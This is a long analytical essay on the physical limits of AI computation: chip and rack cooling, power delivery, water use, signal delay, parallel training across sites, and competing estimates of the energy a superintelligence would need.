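Stacking would save energy in the wires by putting memory closer to the circuits that use it, but it would also put more heat under the same surface. Imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, simulated a GPU with four stacks of memory, each twelve chips high, directly on top of it. According to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*, the GPU's peak temperature reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory was beside the GPU, with the same cooling. Zhirnov and colleagues put the highest working temperature of silicon circuits at about 125 °C.

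Imec then removed one layer from the memory stacks, merged others, cooled the package from both sides and halved the GPU's clock speed. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that these changes together lowered the peak temperature to 70.8 °C. Halving the clock speed slowed AI training by 28%, but the stacked package still did more work per unit of area than the flat one.

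The stacked design saves space, but each GPU does 28% less work. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an operator who is short of space, while one who is short of GPUs would do better to lay the same parts out flat in a bigger hall. These results are simulated, so a real product might do better or worse.

Markov gives an upper estimate of how much faster a solid machine could compute than a flat one, using a 1988 result about machines whose parts exchange signals at a limited speed. If a calculation takes T steps in sequence, a flat machine with unlimited parts needs on the order of the cube root of T steps, and a solid one needs the fourth root. For a trillion steps, that means about 10,000 steps in the flat machine and 1,000 in the solid one. Markov calls the gain significant but not dramatic, and it requires an unlimited number of layers, which nobody could cool.

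### From the chip to the rack

Datacentres mount their computers in racks, steel frames a little taller than a person. A rack of ordinary servers uses perhaps 10 kilowatts. NVIDIA's leading AI racks hold 72 GPUs each. A rack of 72 B300s needs about 137 kilowatts, at 1,900 watts all-in per GPU. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs needs about 180 kilowatts at the 2,500 watts NVIDIA allots to each, though this is an average and the rack's peak may be higher. In 2025 NVIDIA announced a rack design for 2027 that would draw 600 kilowatts.

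The heat that a stream of air or water removes is its mass flow times its heat capacity times the rise in temperature. Letting air warm by 15 °C and water by 10 °C gives:

| Rack | Power | Air needed | Water needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 0.6 m³/s | 0.2 litres/s |
| 72 B300 GPUs | 137 kW | 7.6 m³/s | 3.3 litres/s |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 180 kW | 10 m³/s | 4.3 litres/s |
| Design announced for 2027 | 600 kW | 33 m³/s | 14 litres/s |

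The front of a rack measures about 1.3 square metres. Even if air could flow through all of it unobstructed, it would have to move at about 27 kilometres per hour to cool the Rubin rack and 90, the speed of a storm wind, to cool the 600-kilowatt rack. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the air speed. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat per litre as air, so a couple of hoses can carry away the same heat.

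In a liquid-cooled rack, a metal plate full of fine channels sits on each GPU. Pumps send coolant through the plates to a heat exchanger, where a second loop of water picks up the heat and carries it to coolers outside. The chip has to be hotter than the coolant for heat to flow, and the temperature difference is proportional to the watts per square centimetre. Better plates reduce that difference, so the coolant can be warmer.

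Operators don't have to pack 72 GPUs into a rack. NVIDIA also sells the B300 in air-cooled servers of eight GPUs, which need about 15 kilowatts each, and an operator can put one or two in a rack. Operators choose the dense rack because copper cables carry data at the required rates for only a metre or two. Within that distance, the GPUs in a rack can exchange data over cheap, low-power links almost as if they were one machine.

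### Getting the power in

Dense racks also need thick conductors. Current is power divided by voltage, and today's AI racks distribute power as direct current at about 54 volts. A 180-kilowatt rack therefore carries about 3,300 amps, and a 600-kilowatt rack would carry about 11,000. The power lost as heat in a conductor is proportional to the square of the current, so operators would have to fill much of a 600-kilowatt rack with copper.

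NVIDIA and its suppliers plan to deliver direct current at 800 volts instead. The 600-kilowatt rack would then need only 750 amps, and the loss in the same copper would be about 220 times smaller. Sending direct current from the edge of the hall also removes some power conversions, each of which wastes a few per cent.

The chips still run at about 1 volt or less, so each B300 draws well over a thousand amps. Converters have to sit right beside the chip to keep the current's path short. There is little efficiency left to gain inside the chip, where Markov expected in 2014 that power networks would reach an efficiency of 80 to 90%.

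### Cooling overhead and water

Engineers measure a datacentre's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total power divided by the power its computers use. Older datacentres often have a PUE of 1.5 or more, while large modern ones reach about 1.1. A 100-megawatt site can run 67 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.5 and 91 megawatts at 1.1, a gain of 36%. Going from 1.1 to a perfect 1.0 would add only another 10%.

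Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, can be misleading when operators switch to liquid cooling. The fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so removing them lowers both figures, and PUE can rise even though the site uses less power.

Much of the overhead used to be refrigeration. Cooling a hall to 20 °C on a 35 °C day takes at least 0.05 joules of work per joule of heat removed, and real machines take several times that. Warmer coolant avoids this work. NVIDIA designed its Rubin racks for water supplied at 45 °C, which outdoor air can cool without refrigeration in almost any climate.

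Outdoor coolers come in two main kinds. Dry coolers blow air over pipes, much like a car radiator, and use almost no water. Evaporative coolers let some of the water evaporate, which needs less electricity and works better in hot weather. Each litre that evaporates absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 litres.

A 100-megawatt site that removed all its heat by evaporating water would use about 3.6 million litres a day, as much as some 12,000 Americans use at home. In a dry region, that can be enough for a town to refuse a permit. Worldwide, the amounts are small. If all datacentres had relied entirely on evaporation in 2025, they would have used about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water, compared with the roughly 4,000 that people take from rivers, lakes and wells each year. The 0.7 figure excludes water evaporated by power stations. Operators who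 can't get water can install dry coolers and pay somewhat more for electricity.

### More floor space

Power density would limit total computation only if cooling each rack got harder as the number of racks grew. Cooling does get harder as a single rack draws more power, but the thousandth rack needs the same 4.3 litres of water a second as the first, plus its own share of pumps and outdoor coolers.

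Space costs little compared with chips. The 40,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt datacentre fill about 560 racks. At 4 square metres per rack, including its share of the aisles, they need about 2,200 square metres. With only eight GPUs in each rack, they would need 20,000 square metres. Even at $5,000 per square metre, a generous allowance for a building, the extra space would cost about $90 million. The whole site would cost $4 billion to $5 billion on the IEA's figures, so operating at a ninth of the density would add about 2%, before counting the cost of longer data links.

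By the same calculation, 20-kilowatt racks using all 3.3 terawatts of the world's electricity would cover about 660 square kilometres, somewhat less than Singapore. Nobody could put them all in one place, because they would release five times as much heat per square metre as full sunlight delivers. Spread over an area the size of Germany, they would add about 9 watts per square metre, a few per cent of the sunlight the ground absorbs on average. Nearly all the world's electricity already ends up as heat in homes, factories and offices, so using it for computers would move that heat without adding to it.

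As Cannell argues, coolant flow limits the size of a single compact building, but the limit is very high. Suppose a hall releases 9 kilowatts per cubic metre, counting aisles and ceiling space, and that water enters through a tenth of one side at 1 metre per second and warms by 10 °C. A cube-shaped hall could then be about 460 metres wide before the water could no longer remove its heat. At that size it would use 0.9 terawatts, more than a quarter of the world's electricity, and need more water each second than the Mississippi carries, so finding enough river water would become a problem long before the hall got that big.

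The surface argument also applies to the Earth as a whole, which can lose heat only by radiation, at a rate given by the Stefan–Boltzmann law. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, describes a calculation by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith of when waste heat would bring the planet's surface to 100 °C. They calculate that this would take 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, the rate at which they estimate AI's electricity use has grown recently.

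Their figure corresponds to growth by a factor of about 22,000. That would be enough to reach the boiling point only if all human energy use grew at this rate. The blog's author understood the starting point to be datacentres alone, but 22,000 times their present power is about 10¹⁵ watts, less than 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Datacentres growing by 15% a year from 55 gigawatts would take more than a century to reach the boiling point, and any growth rate is unlikely to last that long.

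Much less heat would still do harm. The Earth radiates to space as if its temperature were about 255 kelvin, and an extra 2 × 10¹⁵ watts would raise that by about 1 °C. This is about 100 times the world's primary energy supply and 600 times its electricity supply. Changes in clouds, ice and water vapour would probably make the real warming larger. At Sharma's 10¹² operations per joule, 2 × 10¹⁵ watts would support 2 × 10²⁷ operations per second, or two trillion brain-equivalents on Carlsmith's middle estimate. The limit applies mainly to nuclear and fossil energy, because solar power mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It depends only on the total heat, not on how tightly the computers are packed.

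## What is lost by spreading a computer out

Spreading a computer over more floor space makes it easier to cool but moves its parts further apart. No signal travels faster than light, and signals in wires and optical fibre travel at roughly half to two-thirds of that speed. If each step of a calculation needs a result from the far side of the machine, every step takes longer on a larger machine.

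### How far a signal gets

A chip running at 1 gigahertz completes a cycle every nanosecond. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a signal in a wire travels about 10 centimetres in that time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres.

The brain's wiring is far slower. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs a full millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. The table shows how many steps a second each system could take if every step had to wait for one signal to cross it:

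| System | Distance | Time to cross | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 10 cm | 1 nanosecond | 1 billion |
| Datacentre hall | 200 m | 1 microsecond | 1 million |
| Brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | 1,000 |
| Two sites in different cities | 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | 200 |
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 20,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 10 |

A computer spread over 200 kilometres of fibre would have the same crossing time as a brain, and each step in the brain takes longer than one crossing. Cannell estimates that a group of nerve cells needs about 10 milliseconds to add up a few incoming signals and pass on the result, and that people recognise what they see in a dozen to a hundred such steps. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre. If a mind with the same 10-millisecond steps were spread over that distance, and every step had to cross all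 of it, each step would take 15 milliseconds. Even in this worst case, the mind would think at two-thirds of human speed.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expressed the same comparison as a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

When S is large, many cycles go by before a signal arrives from elsewhere in the machine. S is about 1 for the brain and was between 0.001 and 0.01 for a 1999 processor. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays began to slow it. His figure is larger because he used the speed of light in a vacuum and the tenth of a second or more in which a mind acts as a whole.

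A mind's maximum size is inversely proportional to its speed. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would have 10 microseconds for each step, enough for light to cross 2 kilometres of fibre. At a million times human speed, it would have to fit within 2 metres.

### Serial and parallel work

Delay matters only when one step has to wait for another. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so adding datacentres can't let it write the last sentence before the first. But a million computers can answer a million people's questions at the same time, because no answer depends on another.

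Most jobs are a mixture. Amdahl's law gives the gain from using N machines when a share s of the work has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1% of a job is serial, 1,000 machines finish it 91 times faster than one machine, and a million machines finish it only 100 times faster. If none of the job is serial, a million machines finish it a million times faster.

As an extreme example, Cannell considers a flat computer 10 centimetres wide that carries out one instruction at a time, each needing a number from a random place in memory. It can manage only a few billion instructions a second, however small its transistors are, because light needs a third of a nanosecond to cross it. He calculates that a fully parallel machine of the same size could do up to 16 orders of magnitude more. Heat would reduce that gain by little more than one order of magnitude. Ten thousand trillion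 switches, each using 1 eV a billion times a second, would release about 16,000 watts per square centimetre, sixteen times what the best cooling might remove.

Cannell would spread a brain-sized network over about 1,000 GPUs because one copy needs all their memory. Together, those GPUs can do enough arithmetic for 1,000 copies, so an operator who chooses parallel work can run them all at about human speed.

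The same amount of arithmetic would be enough to run one copy 1,000 times faster, but the GPUs couldn't fetch the data in time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all of its memory once takes 24 milliseconds. A single copy that used every connection in each step would be slower than a brain, while a thousand copies running in sync can share each reading. Running one copy at 1,000 times human speed would require spreading its connections over more than two million H100s, and nearly all their arithmetic circuits would sit idle. Chips that store each number beside the circuit that uses it, as synapses do, would avoid this problem.

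### Where a training run stops growing

Training is harder to spread out than running copies. The GPUs pass a batch of text through the model's layers and then work back through the layers to find how each parameter, an adjustable number in the model, should change. The next batch needs the updated parameters, and each layer needs the output of the previous one, so both batches and layers are serial. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe four ways to divide up the rest:

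- In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the groups combine their changes once per batch.
- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of the same layer and combine their partial results after every multiplication.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the layers and passes its output to the next group.
- In expert parallelism, GPUs hold different specialised parts of a model that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.

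Each method has a drawback. With 16 pipeline stages and a batch cut into 64 pieces, for example, a simple schedule leaves the GPUs idle for 19% of the time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it. Newer schedules can remove this idle time. But as operators add more GPUs, each one gets less arithmetic to do between data exchanges and eventually spends much of its time waiting.

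Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation to find where this happens in a run of three months. They define the end of efficient growth as the point where GPUs fall below 80% of the rate that a single GPU can sustain. For models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, they found:

| Assumption | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight, with slower links between groups | 2 × 10²⁸ |
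| The same, with all delays cut tenfold | 10²⁹ |
| Fast links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary H100 groups, but batches can grow much faster with model size | 3 × 10³³ |

A faster chip doesn't necessarily help. The older A100 reaches 3 × 10²⁸, slightly more than the H100, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than network speed. NVIDIA's current racks link 72 GPUs at high speed instead of eight, which should help, though Rubin GPUs also do arithmetic much faster.

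Above these levels, training can continue wastefully until delay stops it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks of layers, each needing four sequential multiplications per batch, and at least 9 microseconds per multiplication, including communication. A batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens (word fragments) per batch, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, these would train a model with 430 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations, a figure that more GPUs wouldn't raise.

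If the largest training runs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, as Sharma projects, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations around 2030 and 2 × 10³¹ in 2035. Sharma also expects training to outgrow any reasonable energy budget by then, so energy would become a serious obstacle at about the same time as delay. Money might become an obstacle sooner, since a run of 10³⁰ operations on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

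These estimates could easily be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because the limit depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Nobody has published good evidence on how far developers can increase the batch size or make models wider and shallower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard the last row of the table as rather optimistic.

Moving racks a few metres closer together would barely change the limit, because a signal could travel 1.8 kilometres through fibre in the 9 microseconds. About half of that time is the minimum that a GPU needs for a multiplication, and most of the rest comes from network equipment.

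### Training across several sites

If GPUs had to exchange data at every layer, separating them by 1,000 kilometres would raise the minimum time per multiplication from 9 microseconds to about 5 milliseconds. The largest possible three-month run would fall to 7 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the largest runs of 2026.

Sites that use data parallelism between them need to exchange data only once per batch. On the same assumptions, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations trains 1.6 trillion parameters on about 8 million batches, roughly one a second. A round trip over 1,000 kilometres takes 10 milliseconds, so the delay adds about 1% to the training time. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because at 2 bytes per parameter, each of two sites has to send the other about 3.2 terabytes for every batch.

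Operators have started to build links that can carry this much. DriveNets (2026), which makes networking equipment, announced in July that it had joined two clusters of H200 GPUs, 83 kilometres apart, for the company WhiteFiber. The link carries 111.2 terabits a second. If that rate is available in each direction, it can send 3.2 terabytes in about a quarter of a second, and the GPUs can keep computing during the transfer. A signal should take 0.83 milliseconds to travel through the fibre and back. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) reports a measured round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, so the equipment adds very little delay.

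DriveNets claims that the two sites perform as one cluster. Its test compared two GPU racks at one site with two racks at different sites, a much smaller scale than a frontier training run. WhiteFiber now sells access to the system (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

The largest companies have trained across sites for longer. Google used data parallelism across several datacentres to train its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025. Operators usually keep such sites within 60 kilometres of each other, according to ServerNews' *ИИ на селе*. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains that operators use several sites mainly because one can't get enough power, cooling or space. Google has also designed a network called Virgo to make a whole campus work as a single system.

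ServerNews also describes a test by NetApp and the Japanese telecoms company NTT in which up to 3,000 kilometres of fibre connected GPUs to their stored training data, not to other GPUs. Training a language model took less than 1% longer. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of machine-learning hardware, puts the text that training needs at under 1 megabyte a second, which is tiny compared with the changes that GPUs exchange. The test therefore shows that training data can be stored far from the GPUs, which is easier than placing the GPUs far from each other.

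Sites can also exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips takes about 500 training steps alone before the groups merge their results. The researchers tested it on small models, so it may work less well at the largest scale. If it does work there, sites on different continents could train a model together over ordinary links.

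### Planet-sized computers

Members of the Extropians mailing list were discussing this trade-off in the 1990s. They used "Jupiter brain" for a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. *Jupiter brain substrate*, a message to the list from May 1999, considers one 100,000 kilometres wide and estimates that a signal would take about a second to cross it.

Later that year, Sandberg worked out several designs, including one called Zeus. It is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, containing processors a third of a millimetre wide that switch every picosecond. A signal takes tens of billions of switching cycles to cross the sphere. The number of processors grows with the cube of the radius, and the long links between them get longer, so the volume of the links grows with the fourth power and they take up nearly all the space. On Sandberg's figures, the processors would form a layer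 only 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of cables.

Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, slightly warmer than empty space, so it can shed only 10 gigawatts of heat. Sandberg's Uranos is a swarm of computers orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance. It has far more power and far more surface area for cooling, and by his figures it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. But a signal between distant parts of the swarm takes 11 minutes on average.

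In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he calculated that a computer as large as the Earth could take only about 25 steps a second if each step had to involve the whole machine. But slower computers can be much larger. For one design, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre to a thousandth. A sphere that cools itself only by radiating from its surface can then have a thousand times the radius and do about 30 million times as much computation in total.

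Sandberg proposed handling the delays with a hierarchy, in which small parts work quickly on their own and exchange results less often with distant ones. He noted that brains do something similar, with fast local circuits handling much of perception and movement before slower brain-wide processing begins. A large mind with this structure could still act as a unit, but it couldn't make all its knowledge available to every fast step.

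### One fast mind or many copies

Power density matters most for a single mind that thinks very fast and needs all its parts at every step. To estimate how fast such a mind could get, suppose that matching a brain at human speed takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, that the hardware does 10¹² operations per joule and keeps its memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and that a hall can hold hardware drawing 9 kilowatts per cubic metre.

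At 90,000 times human speed, this mind would use 90 megawatts and fill a cube about 22 metres wide. A signal would take 0.11 microseconds to cross it, which is also how long each step would last. To think much faster, it would have to be smaller while using more power.

The necessary volume is proportional to k/(pη), where k is the mind's speed, p the power density and η the energy efficiency. The width is the cube root of this, and it can't exceed a length proportional to 1/k. Setting the two equal gives

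k ∝ (p × η)^(1/4)

So engineers would have to raise the power density 10,000-fold to make the mind ten times faster. Ordinary chips may still be able to become 170 times more energy-efficient, which would make it 3.6 times faster. With present networks, power density wouldn't limit even this mind, because the 9 microseconds that each multiplication takes would already hold it to about 1,100 times human speed.

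Cannell argues that the brain thinks in close to the fewest possible steps, so no other design could be much faster on the same hardware at the same clock speed. If he is wrong, a better design could think faster without an increase in density.

A large population of separate AIs avoids the problem. The million or so brain-equivalents that a 1-gigawatt site can run could just as well run in several countries. If each sent a thousand characters a second to another site, together they would need 8 gigabits a second, less than a ten-thousandth of what the WhiteFiber link carries.

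Habryka's factory-sized AI and Cannell's superintelligence with more computation than all human brains could both be populations of this kind, so neither needs unusually high power density. Speed matters more for a takeoff within days. If 1% of a ten-year research project has to happen in sequence, 10,000 copies working at human speed would finish the project in about five weeks, and adding more copies would save almost no time. Minds that thought 1,000 times faster could do five weeks of serial thinking in under an hour, but faster thought wouldn't shorten weeks spent waiting for experiments or for a factory to make new chips.

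## How much power a superintelligence would need

A limit on power constrains a superintelligence only if it would otherwise use more. Habryka thought it would need the output of one power station, or ten at most. Cannell's highest estimate is 100 terawatts, and Stiefel and Coggan's is about a fiftieth of the power of the Sun. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by almost sixteen orders of magnitude.

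Apart from Habryka, who gave only a total, everyone multiplied the watts needed to match one brain by the number of brains to be matched:

| Estimate | Watts per brain-equivalent | Brain-equivalents | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | not stated | not stated | 1–10 GW |
| Cannell, hardware as efficient as a brain | 10 | 10 billion | 100 GW |
| Cannell, GPUs running many copies | 1,000 | 10 billion | 10 TW |
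| Cannell, pessimistic case | 10,000 | 10 billion | 100 TW |
| Stiefel and Coggan, outdoing one person | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W |
| Stiefel and Coggan, outdoing humanity | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 24 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |

### Watts per brain-equivalent

Cannell's figure of 1 kilowatt per copy comes from his cluster of 1,000 GPUs, which would draw about 1 megawatt and run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network. Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second would also require 1 kilowatt at Sharma's 10¹² operations per joule. Carlsmith's full range would require 10 watts to 100 kilowatts at the same efficiency.

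In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that economics also limits how much power an AI can use, because one that has to compete with human workers can't use 10,000 times as much energy as a brain. If a brain uses 10 watts, such an AI would use 100 kilowatts, which costs about $88,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, as much as many professionals earn. This is a reasonable limit for AIs that companies would employ by the million, but it doesn't apply to a single research machine, which a government could run at a loss.

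The brain's 20 watts don't include the energy needed to keep the rest of a person alive. The American food system uses about 1,500 watts per person, and the whole American economy about 10 kilowatts per person. An AI that needs 1 kilowatt therefore uses less energy than it takes to feed one American. That energy isn't available to computers, because people would still need to eat, but the comparison makes a kilowatt per mind seem less extravagant.

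### The 100-terawatt estimate

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* asked Cannell why the power budget was relevant, since humanity generates so much power. Cannell answered with his pessimistic case, in which each brain-equivalent takes ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and a superintelligence requires ten billion brain-equivalents. It would then need 100 billion GPUs and a 100-terawatt power plant, which Cannell said was not possible in the near term. That is about five times the world's primary energy supply and 30 times its electricity supply.

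Cannell had told Habryka to study how engineers cool datacentres, but in this comment he argues from total energy supply. The estimate doesn't include area or volume, so it doesn't depend on how closely the GPUs are packed. Both men considered total supply here, but they disagreed about how much of it a superintelligence would use.

The total depends heavily on the hardware. At 1 kilowatt per brain-equivalent, it falls to 10 terawatts, about as much electricity as power stations could generate from the world's whole primary energy supply. At 10 watts, it is 100 gigawatts, less than twice what datacentres used in 2025. Cannell also calculated the total for Yudkowsky's side of the argument. If nanotechnology made computers a million times more efficient, the same ten billion brain-equivalents would need only 100 megawatts and the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs.

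Another forum member had expected a self-improving AI to go far beyond humanity's combined brainpower before anything stopped it, but concluded that electricity would hold it to around a billion brain-equivalents until it could expand the world's energy supply. At 1 kilowatt each, a billion brain-equivalents would use 1 terawatt, a little under a third of the world's electricity. Someone replied that an AI of that size would already be too powerful for people to do anything about. Energy could therefore limit an AI's growth without protecting people from it.

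### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* contains the strongest claim that energy rules a superintelligence out. It gives the power needed as

E = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the brain's 12 watts, f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of people the machine must match together, and s is how far it must surpass them.

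The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million nerve cells, and took more than 8 hours to reproduce one second of their activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many cells, so simulating one this way would take 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than real time. Simulating it in real time would take about 8 × 10¹³ watts.

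Stiefel and Coggan put f at 2.7 × 10¹³, but their own inputs give about 6.5 × 10¹², because they calculate the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10⁸ instead of 2.25 × 10⁸. This fourfold error hardly matters at this scale.

They set G at 8 billion, because people achieve what they do as a society. They set s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human brain and they expect a superintelligence to surpass people by roughly as much as people surpass apes. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. If the machine has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 50 times the world's primary energy supply.

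In their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan call this a "hard limit". In the published version, they call it a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" and restrict the claim to present semiconductor technology. Coggan has since repeated the argument with Chiel and other colleagues in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026), where they cite the equation as evidence that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces.

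Most of the total comes from the level of detail in the simulation. If the supercomputer worked at the full rate the paper lists, 1.46 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performed about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for each simulated second. Simulating a human brain in the same detail would then take 4 × 10²³ operations per second, which is 400 million times Carlsmith's middle estimate and 400 times the level he gave less than a 10% chance of being necessary. The rest comes from the supercomputer's lower efficiency. It performed about 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, some 200 times fewer than Sharma assumes for AI chips in 2026.

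Simulating a device usually takes far more energy than doing its job in some other way. If a person takes ten seconds to multiply two small numbers, their brain uses 200 joules, enough energy for a Rubin GPU to do about 10¹⁵ such multiplications. Brains would therefore look extremely inefficient if they were judged by their ability to imitate GPUs, but that would be as misleading as judging GPUs by their ability to simulate brains.

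Stiefel and Coggan compare intelligence to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But this comparison supports their critics, because a car pulls the cart without reproducing the ox's muscles, and nobody would estimate the car's fuel use from a computer simulation of an ox.

They anticipate this objection and agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they don't accept clever programming as a way around this. They write that an emulation without precise biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but that this would only reduce the problem. For a single person, that saving nearly solves the problem, because dividing 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts by 1,000 gives 970 gigawatts, which is less than the 1,200 gigawatts of American generating capacity they use for comparison. Correcting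 the error in f lowers the figure to about 230 gigawatts, or 7% of the world's electricity.

Even with that saving, outdoing all of humanity would remain impossible, so their conclusion depends on the premise about 8 billion people. They admit that ten people working together don't produce exactly ten times what one produces, but their equation multiplies by the whole population.

Chiel and colleagues list many biological details that artificial networks leave out, including the computing done in a nerve cell's branches, the slower chemical signals and the supporting glial cells. If intelligence depends on these, Carlsmith's middle estimate is too low. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post, treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what a human-level AI needs. That is compatible with a detailed view of the brain, but the bound should count only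 the computation that contributes to thinking, and most of the chemistry in a cell keeps the cell alive. Chiel and colleagues also warn that nobody may know the brain's efficiency exactly until someone defines a biological counterpart of the FLOP, which is fair but applies equally to the value of f.

### What AI systems already use

Working AI systems offer a more direct test, because they do some of the same jobs as people, and companies have reported how much energy they use. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and datacentre overhead. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. These are 860 and 1,200 joules, as much as a brain uses in 43 and 61 seconds. For a question that would take a person several minutes to answer,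 the AI uses less energy than the brain. Both figures come from the companies, exclude training, and mostly describe short, easy requests.

Harder work takes more energy. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test built from real work products in 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. The tasks took experienced professionals about seven hours on average. Expert graders judged the best AI's output as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the cases. OpenAI didn't publish the energy used per task, so any figure is an estimate.

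If the median Gemini answer is about 400 tokens long, Google's figure amounts to roughly 2 joules per token. If a larger model uses 20 joules per token and needs 100,000 tokens for one of these tasks, including its reasoning, it would use 2 million joules, or about half a kilowatt-hour. The professional's brain uses a quarter as much, 500,000 joules, in seven hours. The estimate for the model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and failed attempts use energy too. At 100 tokens a second, 2 to 20 joules per token means that one running AI draws 200 watts to 2 kilowatts, a range that includes Cannell's 1 kilowatt.

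With Stiefel and Coggan's inputs, simulating a brain for the same seven hours would take 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, about a trillion times the AI's energy use. So on the tasks where the AI's work was as good as a person's, it needed far less computation than Stiefel and Coggan argue is necessary.

Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as a refutation, because they exclude success in limited domains. Chiel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the largest supercomputers still don't approximate human intelligence, despite the impressive feats of language models. They mention driving as a task that people find easy and engineers underestimated. A list of tasks isn't the same as general intelligence, but Stiefel and Coggan offer no reason why the remaining abilities should need a trillion times more energy than the ones AI already has.

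### Training a model and running it

Energy per answer leaves out the energy spent creating the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, while running takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. With N parameters and D training tokens,

training operations = 6 × N × D

operations per token when running = 2 × N

The estimate for a factory-sized AI in the thread under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* assumes that a human-level model takes 10²⁸ operations to train, which its author called quite optimistic. It reaches 10³⁶ operations for a model 10,000 times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the human-level model would have about 9 trillion parameters and train on 180 trillion tokens, and the larger model would have 10,000 times as many parameters and train on 10,000 times as many tokens.

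At 10¹² operations per joule, the human-level model needs 10¹⁶ joules and the larger one 10²⁴. The power depends on how long the developers are willing to wait:

| Training time | Human-level model | Model 10,000 times larger | Larger model's share of world primary energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 GW | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ W | 6,700 times |
| 1 year | 320 MW | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 1,700 times |
| 10 years | 32 MW | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ W | 170 times |
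| 100 years | 3.2 MW | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W | 17 times |

A large power station could train the human-level model in about four months. Training the larger model in three months would take about as much power as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Even if ordinary chips became 170 times more efficient, training the larger model would take as much energy as the world's primary energy supply provides in ten years.

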